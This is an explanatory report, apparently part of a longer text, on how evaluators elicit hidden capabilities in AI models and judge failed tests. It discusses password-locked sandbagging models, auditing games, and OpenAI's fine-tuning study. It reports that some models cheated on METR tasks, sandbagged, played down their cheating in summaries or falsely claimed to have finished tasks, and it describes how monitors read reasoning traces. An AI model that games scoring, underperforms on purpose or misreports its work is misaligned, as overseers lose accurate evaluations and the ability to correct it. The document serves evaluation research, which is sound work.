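Researchers can check whether an elicitation method works only if they know what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, and compared the result with the models' performance with the password.

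They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code, and a toy task made of simple functions. For long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and using 512 was not much better than using four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

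Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model surpassed that model but often remained far below its own performance with the password, however many demonstrations it was trained on. This is a problem for evaluators of the most capable models, who may have no source of demonstrations better than the model itself. Greenblatt and colleagues apply the point to Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which relied partly on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

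Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, the locked model produced 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct solutions to reward.

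*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for eliciting capabilities from password-locked models, including examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Jang and colleagues also trained models that could resist when reinforcement learning was used to elicit a capability, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored that capability.

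### The auditing games

In those studies, the researchers knew that the models were concealing capabilities, but a real evaluator doesn't know this and has to avoid mistaking a weak model for one that is. Taylor and colleagues, most of them from AISI, tested whether evaluators could tell the difference, using a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their capabilities. As in the earlier work, these two imitated a weaker model unless they received a password. The other three were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd behaviours to make them look suspicious.

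A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. It spent up to 160 person-hours on the models without training them, and then up to 80 more with permission to fine-tune. A classification counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or 50% or less for a benign model.

| Model | What it really was | Probability without training | Probability with training |
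|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits of speech | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched language | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Small benign model made to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team probably exaggerated some of these probabilities to meet the thresholds, but its mistakes were real. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It had relied mostly on reading transcripts and on trying different prompts to see whether a model suddenly improved. Many prompts helped benign models at least as much as sandbaggers.

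In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on one correct answer per test. Cedar's scores rose so much across several tests that the team recognised it as a sandbagger. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it, and they ran out of time before they could train it on a hacking task. When the researchers later trained Oak on one demonstration from a hacking test, its score on that test rose by about 35 percentage points.

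The password, however, raised Oak's score by only 13 points. The demonstration must have done more than remove the sandbagging. It may have given Oak new ability or brought out ability that even the password left unused. Part of the gain could also be luck, because the method trained the model for many rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test. Either way, the 35 points overstate how much sandbagging had lowered Oak's score. One of the benign models, Baobab, also gained 10 points on a science test after training, which kept the team wrongly suspicious of it.

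Training on a single relevant demonstration removed the sandbagging from both models, but it was not a reliable way to tell which models had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why it did worse before the training.

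The demonstration has to come from the right task. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one subject often unlocked others, but Oak, which underperformed only on hacking, hardly benefited from training on anything else. Training against refusals stopped both sandbaggers from refusing harmful requests, but their scores on other tests mostly fell. This method worked better in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, possibly because their training data often resembled the tests more closely.

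### Would natural hiding respond in the same way?

All these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to follow a simple rule. A model could also underperform because its ordinary training never encouraged a skill, or because it reasoned that a high score would have bad consequences for it. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that abilities would be harder to bring out in those cases, because they had trained their locked models to give strong answers whenever the password appeared.

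They tested part of this objection with small models on the toy task. Some models were trained from the start to hide the ability, while others learned the task first and then learned to hide it. The first group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the ability, but still only a small number. That is mildly reassuring, although the models had only 18 million parameters and the rule was still simple.

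A model that underperformed strategically might also do well on the tasks used for training and still underperform elsewhere. None of the locked models had to work out such a strategy. But a model that had to reason about when to underperform might reveal its plan in writing, which would make it easier to catch than Cedar.

The artificial tests may therefore make elicitation look easier than it would be with a strategic model, and detection look harder. The blue team's poor result is only weak evidence that evaluators would miss sandbagging in today's models. Fine-tuning on single demonstrations worked in these tests, but that is also weak evidence that it would remove sandbagging from future models.

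### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become after its release, when OpenAI could no longer stop anyone from modifying it. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking.

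In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the others. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

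The hacking version improved by less than the margin of error on professional-level exercises, and no version could break through any of five simulated networks unaided. Most of the hacking version's failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up on good approaches. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and had the model choose among several possible actions, but neither added more than four percentage points.

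OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and released gpt-oss. It also argued that the release would add little to the danger from other open-weight models. The researchers had not fine-tuned those competing models, which might have done better with the same training. The comparison therefore favoured gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's argument more convincing. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of small steps can still add up to a dangerous model.

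The study could have missed some ability because the training data was limited, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody restored the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. OpenAI also left out AI self-improvement, reasoning that the model was far from the threshold and that a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

SecureBio, an external organisation, tested the fine-tuned model. OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's automated tests, but that SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough overall. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the method as outsiders, based on a draft paper, descriptions of the training data and early results from another OpenAI model.

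METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. It later counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. One of the most useful was to add training data that more closely resembled the test of laboratory procedures, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI added some. Without it, the model might have fallen short on this test, the most important one, only because it lacked practice.

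METR also asked what results would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore help strengthen the elicitation but not check whether the results justified OpenAI's conclusion.

### How often external evaluators fine-tune

Recent reports suggest that external evaluators seldom fine-tune the leading closed models before release, though nobody appears to have published a count. Charnock and colleagues, who surveyed public evaluation reports in January 2026, found that evaluators usually see only a model's outputs and have days, not weeks, to test it. METR does not mention fine-tuning in its account of the access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Even for gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning, and outsiders reviewed or tested the result.

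This falls short of the basic fine-tuning that METR recommended in 2024. Developers now do most of that work before an evaluator sees the model, and METR's results with GPT-4 suggest that it accounts for much of the available gain. A version without refusals provides some of the rest. But evaluators without permission to fine-tune cannot train the model on a specific dangerous task or check for hidden underperformance with the method that worked on Cedar and Oak.

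Cost explains only some of this. Few evaluators could match OpenAI's budget for the worst-case study, but training on a single demonstration needs little computing power. It does take time, and the blue team did not finish in its 80 person-hours, about half a working week for four people. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week for their whole evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

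Developers also have reasons not to allow fine-tuning. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model might learn how to bypass its safeguards, and a leak would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit this risk by offering fine-tuning through a controlled API, which keeps the weights inside the company. Setting this up would take staff time, which developers may not have in the weeks before a release.

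## Cheating and deliberate underperformance

Evaluators who cannot fine-tune a model have to judge its ability from its runs, which can be misleading. The score overstates the model's ability if the model exploits a flaw in the scoring program, and understates it if the model deliberately underperforms. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of cheating on its tasks. A year later, it found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably estimate the model's ability.

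### Telling the cases apart

Reward hacking means gaining a high score by exploiting the task or scorer instead of doing the intended work. METR calls this cheating, and its definition covers improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. The definition describes what the agent did, so an evaluator can apply it without determining what the model intended.

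Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, so the evaluator has to consider something like intention. OpenAI describes it as strategic, meaning that the model does worse because doing well would conflict with some objective. Besides a low score, the evaluator needs evidence that the model could have done better and held back on purpose.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises tests might behave differently outside them. Awareness doesn't change a score by itself, since a model may notice the test and still do its best. Evaluators can count only the cases where a model states its awareness, usually in the reasoning it writes before answering.

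Suppose an agent has to calculate a shop's average monthly sales from its records, and a scoring program compares the agent's figures with the correct ones. The table shows how a run could go wrong.

| Case | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent misreads the date format | Lowers it, and fairly |
| Refusal | The agent openly declines to process the records | Lowers it, whatever the ability |
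| Broken task | The file of records is missing | Lowers it, whatever the ability |
| Reward hacking | The agent copies the figures from the scoring program's answer file | Raises it |
| Sandbagging | The agent works out the right figures and deliberately submits wrong ones | Lowers it |

An honest error and sandbagging can produce the same wrong figures for different reasons. A refusal is open, unlike sandbagging, so the evaluator at least knows that the score is poor evidence of ability. Broken tasks and reward hacking often occur together. For example, if the evaluator left the answer file where the agent could read it, the task is faulty, but an agent that copied the answers still hasn't shown that it can calculate an average.

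### The same transcript under different instructions

Whether an agent cheated can depend entirely on its instructions. In another invented task, an agent receives a program that takes 40 minutes to analyse a year of weather records. The agent finds results in the folder that somebody saved from an earlier run, and changes the program to load them. The program now finishes in two seconds with the correct output, and the scoring program awards full marks.

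Two transcripts can contain identical commands to load saved results, yet only one may show cheating, because the user's instructions differ. If the user had written "I need these results again quickly, so use anything in the folder", loading the saved results was the best solution, since repeating the calculation would have wasted 40 minutes. If the user had written "Make the calculation faster so that we can use it on next year's records, and don't load saved results", the agent cheated, and its program is useless for next year's records.

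If the instruction had been only "Make this program faster", the agent would have broken no stated rule, though most programmers would guess that the user wanted a faster calculation. An evaluator could argue that the saved file was a bug in the environment, which would make loading it cheating under METR's definition. It would be better to remove the file, state the rule and run the task again, because the original run does not show whether the agent can speed up the calculation.

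A run in which the model cheats can still be evidence of an ability other than the one being tested. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. That takes some skill at hacking, and an evaluator testing for hacking might count it. In a test of ordinary programming, though, the evaluator gets evidence of hacking instead of the evidence of programming ability they needed.

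### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and reviewed METR's post before publication. When METR began running the model on its current suite of software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated in ReAct. The model put exploits in its submissions and, in another task, extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

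METR normally finds such runs by searching the transcripts with language models and keywords, and people also flag suspicious runs by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs it found.

Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. The table shows the agent's success rate under three scoring rules, followed by METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same rules.

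| Cheating runs | Invented task | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 of 6 (17%) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 1 of 2 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 5 of 6 (83%) | Over 270 hours | None published |

The curve that gives a strong model's time horizon depends mainly on its results on the longest tasks. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have involved cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the model failed these tasks every time, which lowers the point where the curve reaches 50% to 11.3 hours.

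If cheating counts as success, the model succeeded at the same tasks every time, which leaves few failures to bring the curve down. The curve then reaches 50% only at task lengths far beyond those METR can test reliably. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The 270-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation, and nobody observed the model completing a task close to that length.

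Without the cheating runs, the curve depends mostly on shorter tasks, which provide little information about where it would cross 50%. The interval for the 71-hour estimate is therefore very wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Each rule also depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure means assuming the model would have failed, which is too harsh if it took a shortcut on work it could have done. Counting it as success treats the exploit as equivalent to the work. Discarding the runs is fair only if the model was no more likely to cheat when it was stuck. If it cheated mostly on attempts that were going badly, the remaining runs make it look better than it is.

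METR's standard rule, counting cheating as failure, is the most defensible of the three scoring rules, because a run with cheating gives no evidence that the model can do the intended work. But METR did not consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest would put it far above every model with a published horizon. The published intervals don't help in choosing between the rules, because they reflect only variation between tasks and runs.

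METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Neither fully replaces the failed measurement, because the scores came from the developer and a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it.

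Whether cheating counts as success used to affect the estimates much less. In November 2025, counting it would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimate by about 40%. The first results for GPT-5.4 suggested a horizon of roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule changes the estimate more than twentyfold. The effect has grown partly because the suite has too few long tasks.

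METR updated its tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Longer tasks should make the estimates for strong models depend less on a handful of runs. Human scoring also removes the automatic scorer that an agent might exploit, although people can overrate work too.

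### Why cheating rates vary

METR believes the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate from one evaluation may therefore not apply to another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's tests of hacking ability, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. On one impossible task, the model used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service, which set off a security alert at AISI.

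OpenAI suggests that the cheating METR saw may come from better instruction following and from training that made the model more persistent. The model would then keep pursuing the goal after the permitted methods had failed. This would fit its behaviour on the impossible task, but OpenAI has not tested the explanation on METR's tasks.

Two other organisations have compared models directly. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety found an 11% probability of cheating for Claude Opus 5.5 on its CheatBench tests, compared with 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the security company Gray Swan's rates as 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Claude's rate was well below Grok's in both comparisons, but the two sets of rates differ too much for an evaluator to use either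 to correct a score from a different set of tasks.

Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. This suggests that evaluators like METR could add a clear rule and repeat the affected tasks, which might show whether the model can do the work honestly. The new results would be less suitable for comparing it with earlier models, though, unless the evaluators gave those models the same instruction.

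### Apollo's tests for sandbagging

To test for sandbagging, Apollo gives a model the same kind of questions with and without a reason to do badly. In the sandbagging condition, Apollo includes information that a high score might lead the developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. The counterfactual condition omits this information. If the model does well in the counterfactual condition but poorly in the sandbagging condition, lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

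Earlier models sometimes did underperform deliberately. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Apollo's *Scheming research* also reports evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any task in this group. In two variants of one test, it answered every question correctly both with and without an incentive to underperform. In another test, where the incentive was to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%.

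Apollo then examined the model's reasoning in the test with the 99.6% score. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52% of samples in the sandbagging condition and 0% in the counterfactual condition. In some of the sandbagging-condition samples, the model explicitly called the situation a sandbagging or deception evaluation. The warning about high scores was supposed to change only the model's incentive, but it had evidently also made the situation look like a test.

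The high score shows that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag on these questions. It doesn't rule out sandbagging elsewhere, since the model may have answered correctly only because it recognised what Apollo was looking for. The purpose of an ordinary test of dangerous abilities might be less obvious, and the model might respond differently. But recognising the test is not evidence of sandbagging, because a model with no tendency to underperform could also recognise it and answer correctly.

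The samples without clear signs of awareness offer a little more reassurance. If each sample was one question, 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs, the model was right in over 99% of those. It therefore behaved well whether or not it said it was in a test, though it might still have recognised the test without writing this down.

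In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI. The earlier system card gave 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across Apollo's tests, so evaluators should compare such rates only within a single report. Even then, a lower rate could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often, as OpenAI and Transformer both point out.

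GPT-5.6 Sol was also often mistaken about what Apollo was measuring. In one sandbagging assessment, it was completely wrong about the purpose in roughly 70% of samples. A model that knows it is being tested but misunderstands the test may still distort the result by changing its behaviour in ways that neither the developer nor the evaluator expects. In a separate assessment, an incentive to answer incorrectly did not lower the model's accuracy. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

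Apollo Research has sometimes drawn no conclusion. By its own account, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ivanov, citing Anthropic's system card, writes in a forum post that the model's strong evaluation awareness was one of the reasons. Declining is reasonable if the evaluator believes that the model's behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but it leaves the developer and the public without an external assessment.

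### What transcripts and reasoning traces reveal

Transcripts are the most direct evidence of cheating, because they contain the agent's commands and the files it opened. A reviewer can see that an agent copied an answer even when the scoring program cannot detect it. But a time-horizon evaluation produces more than a thousand runs, some of them very long, so METR's reviewers concentrate on the runs that searches have flagged. If the searches miss a new kind of cheating, the run counts as a legitimate success. The 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be too high, even though it comes from the strictest of the three rules.

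The commands an agent runs and its final messages are often poor evidence of why it did something. OpenAI describes how AISI tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a set of machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In its summaries for the user, the model often played down its cheating or left it out, although it called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning.

Apollo found a similar problem with GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed an impossible programming task. The rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 7% and 10%, according to OpenAI. Such a claim could mislead an evaluator who relied on the agent's own report, but it would not affect a score computed by running the code.

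Reasoning traces, the records of what a model writes while working out what to do, help evaluators detect both cheating and deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In another set of tests, AISI looked for unwanted actions that a model carried out alongside an ordinary task. Monitors that could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than monitors that saw only its actions, especially when they read the raw text instead of a summary. The reasoning may be the only direct evidence of sandbagging, since a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer.

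A plan to underperform in a model's reasoning trace is strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of full effort, because the trace may leave out some of what determined the answer. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that reasoning traces had become a less dependable check for its newer model GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Differences in access can also distort comparisons between models. AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so it might have found more in the newer model only because it had more to read. OpenAI therefore advises caution with those comparisons.

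Training also affects how reliable a reasoning trace is as evidence. If a developer penalises a model for bad intentions in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the reasoning. It also found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

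This argument is uncomfortable because frequent cheating and rare cheating could both be cause for concern. An evaluator can resolve the problem only with evidence of why cheating declined, such as what the developer changed in training. METR says that nobody can establish the reason with an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

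### Comparing conditions and levels of difficulty

Comparing accuracy across conditions, as in Apollo's tests, does not depend on what the model writes. A large drop in accuracy when a high score has bad consequences for the model is good evidence of sandbagging, particularly if it recurs over many questions. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because it shows only that one incentive had no effect on one set of questions, and another incentive might have a larger effect. GPT-5.5's results also show that it is hard to change the incentive without making the test more obvious.

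Evaluators can also check whether a model succeeds less often as tasks get harder, as it generally should. If an agent completes hard hacking tasks but fails easy ones that need the same skills, or does much worse than its predecessor in a single field, the evaluator should find out why. An isolated success on a very hard task may be a sign of cheating.

Irregular results usually have causes other than deliberate underperformance. A task may be broken, a scaffold may fail in one kind of environment, and a model's performance is often uneven even when nothing has gone wrong. A smooth decline in success also doesn't prove that the model performed as well as it could.

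An evaluator can use such patterns to decide which runs to read first, but cannot identify the cause of a low score from them. Even a clear improvement after fine-tuning would not prove that the model had been deliberately underperforming, as AISI's auditing games showed.

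## How to state a result as a lower bound

Even after an evaluator has dealt with cheating, broken tasks and signs of deliberate underperformance, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If an agent breaks into a practice network without cheating, the evaluator knows that the model can break into that network. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with that scaffold and budget on those runs. It might have succeeded with another scaffold, or with the same one on another attempt.

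Developers and governments often want to know that a model cannot do something dangerous, which requires an upper bound on its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot provide one. They accept that a success shows conclusively that a model has an ability, but argue that a failure is not strong evidence that the ability is missing, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. They think this limit applies to any method that judges a model by its observed behaviour, so more thorough testing would not remove it.

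Even a lower bound covers only the tasks an agent completed and others much like them. An agent that answers 60% of a sample of standard cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on the rest of the set, but real attacks do not come from a standard set, as Barnett and Thiergart point out.

### From failure to inability

An evaluator who concludes from failed tasks that a model cannot do something dangerous relies on five premises:

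- The tasks represent the dangerous work.
- The elicitation was adequate, so other people could not get much more out of the model.
- The model made an honest attempt.
- There were enough runs to make bad luck an unlikely explanation.
- Nobody will improve the agent enough to matter while people still rely on the result.

Critics of METR's work have mostly attacked its tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic, and objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. But if the tasks are easier than real work, as these critics suggest, a model's failure on them is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

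It would be worse for the argument if the dangerous work were easier in real conditions than in the test. Barnett and Thiergart raise this possibility, since a test may be too narrow or may rule out an approach that would work elsewhere. For example, an agent that cannot exploit a flaw in a company's software might still persuade an employee to reveal a password. Evaluators can ask specialists to list other routes, test those too, and compare the results with what agents do in real use, but they cannot test a route that nobody has thought of.

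The main objection to the premise about elicitation is that a new scaffold can change a result dramatically. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the same model exploited 71% in the Naptime project's scaffold, and 100% when it could make several attempts. The 5% was a valid lower bound but would have been far too low as an estimate of the model's limit.

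Such a large jump is less likely once several competent teams have searched for improvements and found little. In 2026, METR compared good scaffolds and found no significant difference between them. In 2024, METR said that if a developer's team could not elicit much greater ability in a month, that was moderately good evidence. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents might later make the improvement easy. The evidence is therefore not proof, but people deciding on a release can act on a probability.

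Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this reasoning for misuse, where evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model or using a version without refusals, provided nobody steals the weights. This advantage is doubtful against a well-resourced state. It also matters much less if the danger is a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human has brought out.

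The assumption that the model made an honest attempt is false if it was sandbagging. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can remove sandbagging, but Barnett and Thiergart note that people cannot write demonstrations of abilities beyond their own. Reasoning traces and tests with different incentives provide some evidence of whether a model is sandbagging. Evaluators can also argue that a weak model would find it difficult to sandbag convincingly across many tasks. This argument is circular if the score in question is the only evidence that the model is weak, so it needs support from earlier models or from ordinary use.

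Assumptions about later improvement are the hardest to justify, because they concern work that nobody has done yet. Soon after o1-preview's release, for example, other people's scaffolds improved its results on coding tasks. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt, without further training. An evaluator can add a safety margin, limit how long the conclusion remains valid, and test again when better scaffolds appear.

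### What 30 failures can rule out

The number of runs is the one premise that evaluators can check with a formula. Suppose an agent attempts a hacking task in 30 independent runs and never succeeds. If its success rate per run is $p$, the chance of 30 failures is $(1-p)^{30}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

After 30 runs without a success, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 9.5% per run. An agent below that limit could still be dangerous. If it succeeds 3% of the time, it would fail all 30 runs about 40% of the time, but someone who tried 100 times would get at least one success about 95% of the time. The evaluator would need 99 runs without a success to lower the limit to 3%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

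Small samples have caused this problem in practice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a simulated attack that an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, had failed in all 16 runs. When OpenAI increased the number of runs to 30, the same system succeeded once. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. An agent that succeeds once in 30 runs on average would fail 16 in a row more than half the time, so the additional runs alone could explain the change in the result.

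The 9.5% limit covers only statistical uncertainty, meaning chance variation between runs, for one model, scaffold, budget and task. If the scaffold gives the agent a broken tool, all 30 runs may fail for the same reason, and 300 more would only make the evaluator more certain of the broken setup's success rate. If GPT-4 Turbo's 5% had come from 1,000 independent runs, the 95% interval would have been roughly 4% to 6.5%, far below the 71% from the better scaffold. Reducing elicitation uncertainty requires trying different prompts, tools, scaffolds, budgets or training.

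An evaluator can also work out what repeated attempts would cost an attacker. If each attempt costs \$100 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs

$$\frac{\$100}{0.02} = \$5{,}000$$

on average. Half of attackers would succeed within 35 attempts, or \$3,500, while an unlucky one in 20 would need more than 148. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost where evaluators can measure success across repeated attempts, because a low success rate may still be dangerous if the attacker can afford to keep trying.

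The same calculation shows that 30 failures establish little about price. At \$100 per run, the 9.5% upper limit on the success rate corresponds to about \$1,050 per success, so the evaluator can rule out only prices below that. The price also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and retry without consequences, which may not be possible if the first attempt triggers an alarm.

A budget per run that seems generous can also be too small for some threats. In its 2024 protocol, METR asked for a computation budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. It acknowledged that a model able to succeed at 20 times the human cost might still be a concern, even though the model would not be economically competitive with people.

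### Thresholds and safety margins

Suppose a developer has promised to take precautions once a model's score reaches a threshold, set at a horizon of one hour. The first run of every task gives an estimate of 45 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 30 to 70 minutes. Because the interval includes the threshold, under METR's 2024 protocol the evaluator must treat the model as above the threshold unless repeated runs of all the tasks bring the whole interval below one hour.

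The evaluator also has to correct for stopping early. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a single 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below it. Each further look at the results raises the chance that at least one interval will do so, and an evaluator who stops at the first favourable result would therefore clear too many models. The correction is to require stronger evidence at each look.

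Repeating runs only helps if differences between runs are the main source of uncertainty. METR's current intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which more runs of the same tasks will not reduce. If the interval stops shrinking while it still extends above the threshold, the evaluator would have to add new tasks or treat the model as having crossed the threshold. METR accepted 95% confidence in 2024 because it expected more uncertainty about whether the threshold was in the right place.

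A safety margin allows for ability that the measured score leaves out. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) do not specify how large this margin should be. METR (2024) ran its GPT-4 experiments partly to estimate the margin.

An evaluator cannot use the same margin for a time horizon after careful elicitation as after very little. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task doubles in length. If all the tasks in those experiments were the same length, METR's improvement from 30% to 38% would multiply the horizon by about 1.5, and the improvement from 5% to 30% through OpenAI's post-training would multiply it by about 11. A measured horizon of two hours would then become three hours for a model that had already gone through post-training, but more than 22 hours for one that had not. These figures are only illustrative, because METR's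 tasks varied in length.

The margin also depends on the developer's plans. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to allow for fine-tuning by anyone, and one that plans to train a larger version has to allow for the extra training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any margin can reliably allow for the extra training. A margin gives a warning only if some weaker, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one, and a single advance in training or elicitation could produce both together. Time horizons have grown fairly steadily, which is some evidence against sudden jumps, but a dangerous ability may not grow at the same rate.

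In 2024, METR judged that a model with a horizon below one hour posed little risk of catastrophe, whether the developer kept it, used it internally, released it, or scaled it up by as much as four times. That judgement is now only of historical interest, because METR calculated the 2024 score differently from today's horizons, and the leading models passed one hour on the current measure in 2025. METR then needed an argument for models that were much more capable but, in its view, still not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

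### The arguments for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

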